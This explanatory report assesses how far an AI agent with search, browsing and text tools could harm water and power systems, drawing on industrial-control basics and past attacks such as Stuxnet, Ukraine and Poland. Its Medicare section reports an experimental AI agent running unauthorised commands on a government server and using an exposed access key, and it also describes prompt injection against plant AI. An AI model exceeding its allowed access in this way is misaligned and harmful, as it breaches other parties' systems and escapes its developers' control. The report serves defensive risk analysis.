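# How much harm an AI model with limited tools could do to critical infrastructure

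## Industrial control systems, language models and levels of harm

Industrial control systems are computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, chemical dosers and the breakers on a power grid. Engineers call these computers and the networks between them operational technology (OT), as distinct from information technology (IT), which handles an organisation's e-mail, billing and documents. In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST, the US standards institute, lists sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, from dams to health care, and finds OT in all of them. A language model produces text, and some models can also search the web, open pages and send text to websites. The harm such a model could do to a water or power system depends on what lies between its text and the equipment.

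Suppose someone tells a model with a browser to stop a particular small town's water supply. The model can look up the utility, read the council's minutes and write a plan, but none of this stops a pump. To cut off the water, the attack must succeed at each of four steps.

Reach means that the model has a path to equipment that matters to the town's water. The path may run directly over the internet, through the utility's office network, or through a person who works there. Access means that the equipment accepts the instruction, for example because it requires no password or because the sender has one. A physical effect is a change in the process, such as the pump stopping and staying off. Damage is the resulting harm, such as dry taps, burst pipes or injuries, and it depends on how soon staff or automatic protection reverse the change.

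Attackers passed the first three links in Braham, Minnesota, in July 2026, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). On a Monday morning, a local operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Crews took the plant offline while they looked for the cause, and the city asked its about 1,700 residents to save water and drew on water stored in a tank. Workers then took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again within a couple of hours. Because of the stored water and the manual control, the attack did almost no damage.

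### How a plant is controlled

In a town's water system, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a storage tank and sends the reading to a controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level that the operators want, and sends a command to the motor that drives the pump filling the tank. NIST calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator (the part that acts on the process, here the motor) a control loop. The controller repeats a cycle of reading its inputs, running its program and sending its outputs. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

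Because the controller runs its program repeatedly, it can undo an intruder's change. An intruder might write "off" into the place in the controller's memory that holds the pump command, and the controller may store it. On its next pass, the program reads the tank's level and, if the tank is low, writes "on" over the intruder's value. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, lists this among the reasons why a successful write may change nothing. The value may also have no role in the process, or may be too weak to hold the process in the state the attacker wants. The right value can also be hard to find, since one make of controller may store the pump command under a name and another under a number, and either label may be meaningless to an outsider.

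Staff watch the process on an operator interface, a screen that shows readings and alarms and lets them change set points. At some sites it opens in an ordinary web browser. A utility with wells and pumping stations spread over a district also needs to supervise them all from one place, and uses SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to do so. A server in a control centre collects readings from each site at fixed intervals, every five or sixty seconds in NIST's example, over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, and can send back new set points. Between these exchanges, the controller at each site runs its own pump. An intruder can therefore affect one site from its controller, but may be able to send commands to all of them from the control centre.

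People can also run the equipment themselves. NIST advises designers to let a plant step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to manual operation with no automation. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that during the attacks of July 2026, some utilities switched to manual operation and some told residents to boil their water.

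NIST recommends a buffer zone with firewalls between the office network and the control network, so that no traffic passes directly between them, and separate accounts and passwords for each. Some operators also install a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the plant but not in. With these barriers in place, an intruder who can read a utility's e-mail is still outside its control network. In practice the separation is often incomplete, because operators add connections so that managers can see production figures and engineers can repair remote sites without driving to them. In one of NIST's example SCADA layouts, the corporate network has access to every control centre.

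None of these barriers protect a device connected directly to the internet. Attackers reached a well in Brown City, Michigan, through a cellular connection and changed a network setting, and the well produced no water for about two hours (Topping, 2026, *Cyberattack knocks water well offline in Brown City, Michigan*). Utilities also cannot always fix a known weakness quickly. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told NPR that the manufacturer of such a device has to certify a fix before anyone can install it.

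Engineers add a safety system to a process that could kill people if it went outside its safe limits. The system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it forces the process into a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one, but a small town's well may not. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls could not disable the protection. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Safety systems protect people and machinery, but they don't protect the supply of water or power, which stops when a plant shuts down.

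### An agent with limited tool access

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or runs out of turns. A separate program, which Zhou and colleagues call the runner, checks each request, executes it and returns the outcome as text. An agent's effect on the world therefore depends on what its runner can execute. For example, if the model writes a working attack program that the runner has no means of running, the agent has produced only text.

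From here on, limited tool access means that the agent can search, read pages and exchange text over the web. It has no connection to an industrial network and no supplied credentials, and it cannot run code that communicates over a network. In many published tests, the agent starts with much more access. In *PLCBench*, it begins with a network path to a controller, a command line, Python and public software libraries for industrial protocols, and the test does not include breaking into the plant.

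*PLCBench* still helps show where an attack can fail, because Zhou and colleagues score six steps separately. The agent has to find the service the controller answers on, read valid data from it, write a value it accepts, write one that the running process uses, push the process into a warning condition, and hold it in the harmful state named in the task. The test gives the agent reach from the start, except that it must find the right service. The second and third steps correspond to access, and the last three to physical effect. The test does not cover damage, because the controllers are real but the process they drive is simulated.

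The agent's limits do not apply to a person who reads its output. That person can run a program that the agent could only write, and a utility employee can physically reach the pump. The harm a model could do alone is therefore distinct from its uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could do without it. A model might give a beginner substantial uplift but an experienced intruder very little.

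### The two stages of an industrial attack

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), written for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is a widely used account of how attackers get from a computer to physical machinery. Michael Assante had been chief security officer of the corporation that oversees reliability standards for the North American grid, and Robert Lee heads Dragos, an industrial security company. They started from a 2011 Lockheed Martin model of intrusions into office networks and found that an attack on a physical process needs a second stage.

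Stage 1 is the intrusion, and it resembles espionage. The attacker studies the target, often from public sources, picks a way in, and enters by exploiting a flaw or using stolen credentials. The attacker then sets up a channel for sending commands and receiving data, moves through the network, and collects information about the plant, such as engineering files and network layouts. Much of this material is stored on office computers. Stage 1 is complete when the attacker has compromised the control system's security and can go on to act against the process.

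In stage 2 the attacker uses that material to build an attack that will have the intended effect on this particular plant. This work normally happens elsewhere, because experiments on the live plant could give the attacker away. The attacker then tests the attack on similar or identical equipment, which may mean buying the hardware if the attack is a serious one. After testing, the attacker delivers and executes it, perhaps while feeding the operators false readings so that everything looks normal. A long time can pass between the two stages. Assante and Lee found no documented stage 2 for Havex, malware that gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. Stuxnet, which reportedly destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, completed both stages.

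Stage 2 long seemed to require specialists because its obstacles are engineering problems. The attacker has to know how the process behaves, why it was designed that way and what the safety system will do when a reading drifts. Knowing how to break into computers does not provide this process knowledge, and what an attacker learns about one plant transfers poorly to another. Two waterworks may use the same controller but have different pipes, tanks and pump start sequences, so that a command that empties a tank at one does nothing at the other. The attacker then needs equipment and time for testing, and someone who can judge whether the test resembles the real plant.

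Assante and Lee did not think every attack needs all of this. They rated disrupting a control system as much easier than manipulating a process in a designed way, but thought only attackers who can manipulate the process could cause significant harm, such as predictable destruction of equipment. They also noted that attackers can skip stage 1 if control equipment is exposed to the internet, and need much less effort if the safety system is on the same network as the ordinary controls.

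The attacks of July 2026 fit the easy end of that scale and suggest that stopping a pump for two hours does not require a team of process engineers. More than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days, and at least 12 states reported similar incidents, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. The attackers did not exploit a conventional software flaw.

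Language models give another reason to doubt that attackers need specialists. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI against a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, Dragos concluded that the models had helped someone with no earlier aim of attacking OT to find the control environment and work out a route towards it, though the attempt to enter it failed. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that five US agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens controllers in August 2026. Both cases mainly concern reach and access. Whether a model can also replace the engineer who predicts how a particular plant will respond is a harder question, which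 the Monterrey case can't answer because the intruder never got into the control environment.

### Five levels of harm

"An attack on a water system" can mean a rude message on a screen or a poisoned city. Five levels keep such outcomes apart:

- Nuisance: people notice the attack and have to clean up after it, but the service continues.
- Local interruption: one site or town loses a service for hours or a few days, and nothing breaks.
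- Equipment damage or injury: at one site, machinery needs repair or replacement, or somebody gets hurt.
- Regional outage: many towns, or a large part of a power grid, lose service together for hours or days.
- Catastrophe: many people die, or a large region goes without an essential service for weeks or longer.

The messages that hackers put on industrial machines at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023 were a nuisance. Braham and Brown City had local interruptions. A notice to boil water is at the same level, because the taps still run but the water isn't safe to drink. Stuxnet damaged equipment. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid, which began in 2015, caused regional outages.

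Each level describes the result at the place attacked, regardless of the attacker's skill or intention. If thirty towns each lose a pump for two hours, that counts as thirty local interruptions, and the number matters when adding up the total harm. They would become a regional outage if the failures combined, as they can on a power grid. NIST describes how losing a communications link could take a large generating unit offline, cut power at a substation and unbalance the grid, causing blackouts over large areas and then failures in water treatment and fuel supply. The levels are also only roughly ordered by harm. A two-hour blackout across a province is one level higher than an explosion that kills three workers, but it may do less harm.

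## What a model can reach with search, a browser and text

An agent that can only search the web can't cause even a nuisance at a waterworks by itself, because a search changes nothing there. If it also had a password to the operator interface, it could stop a pump. The table uses a small town's waterworks to show eight kinds of access, from least to most, with each row adding to the ones above it.

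| The agent can | What it could touch at the waterworks | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Nothing; it sees titles and excerpts about the utility | Full documents and every computer at the utility |
| Read pages | The public website, council minutes, tenders, equipment manuals | Anything behind a login |
| Submit forms and log in | Fault reports, the billing site, any web-based control screen that lets it in | Controllers with no web page, accounts whose password it lacks |
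| Send messages | Staff, contractors and suppliers | Equipment, unless a person acts on the message |
| Run code, without a network | Nothing new; it can analyse files and write programs | The same equipment as before |
| Open any network connection | Every device that answers from the public internet | Devices behind a firewall or on private lines |
| Use valid credentials | Whatever the account's owner can open | Equipment that the account doesn't cover |
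| Write to a control system | Set points and commands for pumps, valves and chemical dosers | Hand-operated equipment and separate safety systems |

Limited tool access covers the first four rows but excludes any account that someone would have to give the agent. The rows are only roughly in order, because at many sites an agent with a browser and the right password could do more than an agent that can run code and open any connection but has no password.

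### Searching and reading

A search tool returns titles and short excerpts from an index that the search company built earlier, so a search sends no request to the utility's computers. Opening a page does send a request to a server, but a small utility's website often runs on a hosting company's server that has no link to the pumps. An attacker can still learn a good deal from reading. Council minutes may name the contractor who maintains the wells, a tender may give the make of the new controllers, and the manufacturer's manual explains how they work. Assante and Lee describe an intrusion as beginning with this kind of study.

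Public pages seldom show how a particular plant works. That information is in documents such as network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and descriptions of the order in which machines operate. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), international guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, tells operators to protect these documents because they stay useful to attackers for a long time. An agent that can only read public pages might therefore learn which controller a waterworks bought, but not which pump that controller runs or what happens when the pump stops.

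### Forms, logins and messages

The agent first affects something outside its own conversation when it submits a form. Most forms on a utility's website go to billing or customer service. A false report of a burst main could be a nuisance by sending a repair crew out at night. A login page for a control screen matters far more, but the agent would need a password unless the owner had left the screen open to anyone.

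An agent that can send messages can write to people who have the access it lacks. A message can affect a waterworks' equipment only if the recipient follows its instructions.

### Why a browser can't command most controllers

Browsers and most controllers use different message formats. A browser sends requests in HTTP, the web's format. Each request names a page and may carry text from a form. Many controllers instead use an industrial protocol such as Modbus, whose messages are short strings of numbers that identify a device, an operation, a location in the device's memory and sometimes a value. If a browser contacts a controller that accepts only Modbus, the controller can't interpret the request and does nothing. A web page can't get round this, because browsers don't let pages open a raw network connection and send arbitrary data.

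A model may know the protocol and write the correct message, but an agent with only a browser cannot send it. The controller at a remote well may have no internet address and communicate only over a cable or a private radio link. Connecting AI to a plant is difficult even for the plant's owner. CISA and its partners list proprietary protocols and older equipment without standard data formats among the difficulties.

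Web-based operator interfaces let a person control plant equipment from a browser that doesn't handle the industrial protocol. A small server at the plant presents the process as a web page. When someone clicks a button to stop a pump, the server translates the click into an industrial protocol message and sends it to the controller.

Vendor cloud accounts also give remote access to plant equipment. A device at the plant connects to the manufacturer's servers, and staff log in to the manufacturer's website from home to check readings or change a set point. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop this traffic, because the plant's device starts the connection. An agent with a browser and the password could use such an account as easily as an employee could. A maintenance contractor's account may cover many customers, so one password can give access to more than one plant.

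### What a text-only agent misses

An agent that gets past the login page may still be unable to read the operator interface. These interfaces often show the plant as a drawing, with pipes, tanks and pumps that change colour when they run. A tool that extracts only the text might return two pump names, the words "on" and "off" and a few numbers, without showing which belongs to which. Some interfaces draw the whole screen as a single image, from which the tool extracts nothing useful. The engineering drawings attached to public tenders are often scans, which pose the same problem. A browser tool that returns screenshots to a model able to interpret them would solve much of this, and many commercial agents have one.

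The agent also lacks live process data. After stopping a pump, an operator can watch the tank's level fall over the next ten minutes. A tool that fetches a page once gets a snapshot, which may contain old values or empty boxes if the page updates its numbers over a continuing connection. The agent then can't determine whether its command took effect, whether the controller's program reversed it, or whether staff have switched to manual control.

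Some browsing tools also can't maintain a login session. A website remembers a login by giving the browser a small piece of data, which the browser returns with each request. A tool that starts afresh for every page loses this data and ends up back at the login page. Time limits cause a related problem. An agent that finishes its task at midnight can't carry out an attack that would work only when demand peaks in the morning, because something has to be running and logged in at that hour.

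The lack of images, live data and a lasting session hinders crude attacks less than attacks meant to break something. Stopping a pump may take one command and no observation, and that can be enough to cause a local interruption. Overfilling a tank or damaging a motor usually requires the attacker to see how the process responds and adjust.

### Code, connections and credentials

Code that can't reach a network can't directly affect a waterworks, but it can help the agent prepare, for example by checking that a program runs. If that program can open any kind of network connection, the agent is no longer limited to the message formats a browser can send, because public software libraries can compose messages in the common industrial protocols. Outside a test such as *PLCBench*, which supplies a path to a controller, an agent with these tools would still face the plant's firewalls and could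 contact only systems that respond to connections from the internet.

Credentials change how other systems treat the agent. A billing clerk's account gives access to e-mail and customer records, while a maintenance contractor's may give access to the pump controls. Where a password is the only proof of identity, the system can't distinguish an intruder who has it from the employee. The agent can then do only what the account's permissions allow, however skilled it is.

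### The Medicare portal breach

An agent can sometimes gain more access than its developer intended. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model on research questions that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. The model did not have the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

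The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the service is a separate, dated website where researchers look up aggregate figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes this timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

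When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the government server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. In the table's terms, the agent had gained the ability to run commands.

OpenAI has changed its account of what the agent took. It first told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an e-mail of 10 September that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), posted on 28 September, OpenAI admitted unauthorised access to government websites and apologised. According to IT-Online, the statement included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI reported no access to patient records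 in either account, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

The breach involved no physical system. The website publishes statistics, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the Medicare system itself was not compromised, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On the scale of harm used here, the breach was a nuisance because it led to investigations and repairs but no reported loss of service. An agent might obtain files from a similarly weak public website at a water utility in the same way. It would then have access to a web server, but not yet to the office network or the control network.

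Published accounts of the case describe the task as internet-based research but don't list the agent's tools, so it is unclear whether the agent had only a browser or could also run code. This makes the case weaker evidence about models with limited tools. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" at a parliamentary hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. His description and the website's age suggest that the site's weakness mattered at least as much as the agent's skill.

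OpenAI's review also found that its agents had come across credentials that nobody gave them. At the Victorian Department of Health, they found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system for its configuration and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the department had meant to be accessible. An agent supplied with no credentials may therefore still find some. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes agents under test in 2026 acting outside their intended limits at several organisations, so an agent's actual access can differ from what its developer intended.

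### Refusals and account monitoring

Companies that offer models to the public train them to refuse harmful requests, and some also run classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had these classifiers switched off during its cyber tests in July 2026. According to CyberScoop, the institute pointed out that the public doesn't get the models in this condition. Such tests can therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could get a model to do.

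A model is most likely to refuse a plainly harmful request, such as one to cut off a town's water. It is less likely to refuse questions that help an attacker prepare, because a maintenance engineer might ask the same things, such as how a certain controller handles a lost connection. An attacker can also spread these questions over many conversations. In the Monterrey case, the safeguards on commercial models did not stop the intruder from getting such help.

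Account monitoring looks at the whole pattern of use. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can examine requests and tool results, close an account and warn the target. It can't do this if an attacker has downloaded the model and runs it on private computers, where the attacker also decides whether to use classifiers.

A review after the fact can take weeks, so it can't stop a command that takes effect in seconds. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a search through what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. Information Age reports that, the week before the parliamentary hearing, the company said its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more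 than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The incidents occurred in OpenAI's own internal runs, so the delay doesn't measure how quickly the company would notice a customer attacking a utility.

The target may not notice a breach either, especially if the model copies a file rather than stopping a pump. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach.

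### AI that operators connect to their own plants

Some operators have already given AI the access described in the table's last row. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% could send commands or data to the controls, usually through the cloud. A further 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could.

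The share of all plants with such a connection is smaller than these figures may suggest. If each organisation has one deployment, at most about one in ten (26% of 37%) runs AI that it knows can write to its controls, and about as many again may have such a connection without knowing it. The true shares would be lower, because the 37% includes pilots. The press report gives no sample size. The SANS Institute planned to present the results jointly with OPSWAT, which sells security products to industrial operators and so benefits from concern about such risks.

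The survey also does not show that language models are running pumps. CISA and its partners note that the AI near the equipment is usually a predictive model, which might forecast a machine's failure from its vibrations, while language models are mostly used in the business offices on data exported from the plant. A predictive model that adjusts a set point can make mistakes, but nobody can give it a new task by writing to it.

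The agencies warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. An outside agent limited to text could, in principle, influence a plant this way without using any industrial protocol, if the operator's model read the text, followed the instructions and had write access that let it send commands. Any of these conditions can fail, and neither the survey nor the guidance reports a case in which all three held.

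A typical system combines one company's AI platform, another's cloud servers and the automation vendor's equipment. According to the SANS report, no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the controls, which is why write access is uncertain. An attacker who took over the connection could move a set point beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or make a change too fast for the process to absorb. Either could shut the plant down or trigger its safety system.

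Michael Hoffman, the survey's author, recommends checking set points from AI against the equipment's specifications, as control systems already do with values that operators enter. Further checks between the AI and the controller would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. A person would have to approve changes that affect safety. The automatic checks apply to the value itself, so they work whether a bad set point comes from an attacker or an AI error. They would not catch a harmful command within normal limits, such as turning off a pump at the wrong time.

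The agencies' guidance, published in December 2025, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", partly because they can produce plausible but false information. It advises operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also advises testing new systems away from the live plant before using them there. Where possible, the plant should send data to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant. For example, an AI that predicts when a generator will need repair can work with read-only data, so an attacker who takes over the AI can't use it to reach the generator.

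The guidance is voluntary. An operator can't tell whether it follows this advice if it doesn't know whether its AI can write to the controls. The agencies also want every process that uses AI to have a fallback to traditional automation or manual operation. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill of running equipment by hand, as workers did in Braham.

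## What tailored attacks on infrastructure required

Attackers build a tailored attack for a single site or type of equipment after studying it. Some operators now give AI write access to their controls, but the attackers in the best-known cases had to gain that access from outside. They learned how the plant worked and, in several cases, wrote software for it. Investigators have reconstructed several such attacks since 2010, which allows a comparison between what the attackers had and what a model with a browser has.

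### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that reprogrammed controllers at a uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind needed for reactor fuel or bombs. A centrifuge's rotor can crack if the gas pressure gets too high or the speed changes in the wrong way. An antivirus company in Belarus found the malware in 2010. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates the malware's development to as early as November 2005 and the release of a first version to as early as November 2007.

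In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the industrial security consultant Langner (2013) reconstructed Stuxnet's two separate attacks from the code and from what he could learn about the plant. The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that often broke, so the plant had valves that isolated a failing machine while the others in its group of 164 kept running. Other valves let gas out when the pressure rose.

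The malware took over the controllers of the isolation valves. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the process looked normal to the staff and the alarm software showed no fault. It then closed the valves at both ends of the group, and gas kept flowing in but could not leave. The relief valves had their own small controllers, which would normally have opened them. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any reading as normal.

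The later attack, from 2009, was much simpler and changed the speed of the rotors. One run raised the speed by about a third for fifteen minutes. The next, about a month later, slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes in all. Rotors of this type vibrate at certain speeds as they speed up or slow down, and can break each time they pass through one of those speeds.

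According to Langner, whoever designed these attacks had to know how the plant's centrifuges, valves and sensors behaved together, which they could not have learned from its network traffic and computer settings alone. He suggests that their source knew the plant in great detail. He concludes that they tested the attacks on a set of working centrifuges filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently. He considers such a test plant beyond the reach of criminals and terrorists.

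Writing the code took fewer resources. Researchers at the security company Symantec guessed in their *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers, might have needed six months. They labelled this as speculation. The dates McDonald and colleagues found suggest the whole campaign took several years.

The controllers had no direct connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the malware in. The first version needed a person to bring an infected file or laptop to the engineers who programmed the controllers. Later versions spread by themselves between computers and memory sticks. They used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed in its software, and two stolen digital certificates that made parts of the malware look legitimate. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.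 Langner believes the attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and regularly connected their laptops to its equipment.

How much damage Stuxnet did is still unclear. Langner points out that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes. He estimates that it set the Iranian programme back by two years. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, so destroying the running ones would not have stopped the programme for long. Critics have called Stuxnet a failure because it broke too few machines. Langner thinks the makers held back on purpose, since they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out and leave the engineers puzzled.

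The pressure attack would also have become useless if the number of centrifuges in a group changed, and Iran did change it over time. The makers could not withdraw the malware after releasing it. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

Iranian television broadcast footage of the plant's control room in which the screens showed the layout of the pipes, valves and sensors. Langner had assumed the plant's design was secret until he found this footage. Public sources can therefore reveal more about a secret plant than one would expect, but a text-only browsing tool would have missed this information because it was in pictures. Langner also knew what to look for because he had the malware.

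### The Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers from the utilities' own control screens. They struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour, and power returned after several hours. These details come from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, a centre through which North American electricity companies share warnings. Assante and Lee, who wrote the analysis with one other person, applied their two-stage model to the attack.

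The attackers had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier. They e-mailed infected Word and Excel files to employees, and the malware was installed when an employee enabled macros, which are small programs inside a document. The investigators saw no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw. The attackers then collected passwords and used them to connect remotely from the office networks to the control networks. These connections appear to have required only a password.

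Each company ran different control software, so the attackers had to learn three systems. They took over the operators' workstations and opened the breakers at 27 or more substations. This caused the outage, and the software they had written for the attack served mainly to prolong it. For example, they replaced the firmware (built-in software) of the devices that pass commands from the control room to the substations, so that staff could not close the breakers remotely. They also erased workstations and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. In at least one company, they reconfigured the backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would lose power too.

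Staff switched to manual operation and restored the supply. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. The effect on the three companies was probably critical, and in February 2016 they were still running their grids with restricted controls. E-ISAC and SANS thought the attackers' greatest strength was the long reconnaissance that let them coordinate an attack on many sites, and they were highly confident that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand.

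Some of that reconnaissance needed only a search engine. Suppliers had published lists of the equipment they had installed in Ukraine, including versions, and anyone could look up who had made each company's control software. A model with a browser could have done this part of the work, but it could not have spent the following months inside the networks.

A year later, attackers used software to do the switching. On 17 December 2016, part of Kyiv lost power for an hour, according to *Industroyer* (2017), by the security company ESET. ESET named the malware Industroyer, and Dragos named it Crashoverride. *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017) describes a modular program with two backdoors for keeping access, a launcher and four payloads, each for a different industrial communication protocol. ESET found that the malware could directly operate switches and breakers in substations through protocols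 used around the world. According to *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a paper for the Virus Bulletin security conference, it was the first malware to disrupt a power grid largely by itself.

At first, it was unclear whether this malware had caused the outage. ESET left the question open, and E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used in the December 2016 Ukrainian Power System Attack* (2017) includes the word "Reportedly" in its title. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* links the malware to the outage without reservation and describes it as a framework that attackers could reuse on grids in other countries.

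An hour without power in one part of a city was a modest result for so much development work. Besides opening breakers, the attackers had tried and failed to disable protective relays, devices that monitor the current and disconnect a line or transformer before a fault can destroy it. Dragos later reexamined this failure and interpreted the outage as only a first step. With the relays disabled, the attackers could then have physically damaged transmission equipment. SecurityWeek reports that Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher behind this reassessment, believes they also wanted wider outages. He inferred these aims from the code and the sequence of events, so they are less certain than the failure to disable the relays.

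### Triton, Ukraine in 2022 and FrostyGoop

In 2017, intruders installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It worked on only one manufacturer's controllers, so its makers must have studied that product closely. The plant shut down and nothing broke. The attackers may have wanted to disable the safety system before causing an accident, but nobody has shown what they planned to do next. If that was the plan, it failed because the shutdowns drew attention to the malware.

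Attackers cut power in Ukraine again in October 2022. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that they had sent commands to the breakers through the utility's own control software. Unlike the 2016 attackers, they did not have to write malware that could operate breakers through grid protocols. They still had to get into the system that ran the control software and know how to use that software.

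In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left apartment blocks without heat in freezing weather. Dragos connected it with FrostyGoop, malware that sends commands over the Modbus protocol. Devices from many manufacturers accept Modbus commands, so such malware is not specific to heating or to one make of controller. The attackers still needed a way to reach the company's controllers and knowledge of which values to change.

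### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms in Poland, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national teams for computer security incidents, describes the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). It concluded that the attackers wanted only to destroy, and compared the attacks to arson.

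At the wind and solar farms, the attackers entered the substations that connect the farms to the grid and studied the devices there. Following a partly automated plan, they then damaged the firmware of controllers, deleted system files and ran wipers, which are programs that erase data. The grid company could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept producing electricity because the attackers had disabled the equipment for remote supervision, not the equipment for generation.

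The attackers had been inside the large heat plant's network for a long time. They had stolen sensitive operational information and gained accounts with broad privileges. When they tried to start their wiper, the plant's security software blocked it, and customers did not lose heat.

The attackers got further at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska took more than three months to find out how, and published its findings in August 2026 as *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers started at a wind farm, where the remote-access device was open to the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. A cellular router behind that device connected the farm to the grid company over a private mobile network, which was misconfigured so that every device on it could contact every other. From 18 December the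 attackers searched this network, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password, and went through it into the plant's control network.

They explored that network for a week. They tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's firewall and failed both times. They also found no working password for two computers that accepted remote connections. On Christmas Day they connected to three Siemens controllers, probably to study them. They returned at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December, switched controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password so that staff could not restart or reprogram them. This stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process.

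The operators reset the controllers to their factory state and loaded saved copies of the programs. They started at about half past seven, while the attackers were still in the network. The plant briefly lost production, but its customers lost neither heat nor electricity. On the scale used here, the attack was therefore a nuisance, apart from the damage to control devices. The plant at first blamed the stoppage on contractors who were doing maintenance that day. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew of the other attacks.

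The turbine stopped only eleven days after the first recorded search of the private network. The attackers may not have picked this plant in advance, since they seem to have come across its controller while searching. But one of their scans inside the plant began at the SCADA system's address, so CERT Polska suspected they had already identified the system in earlier reconnaissance.

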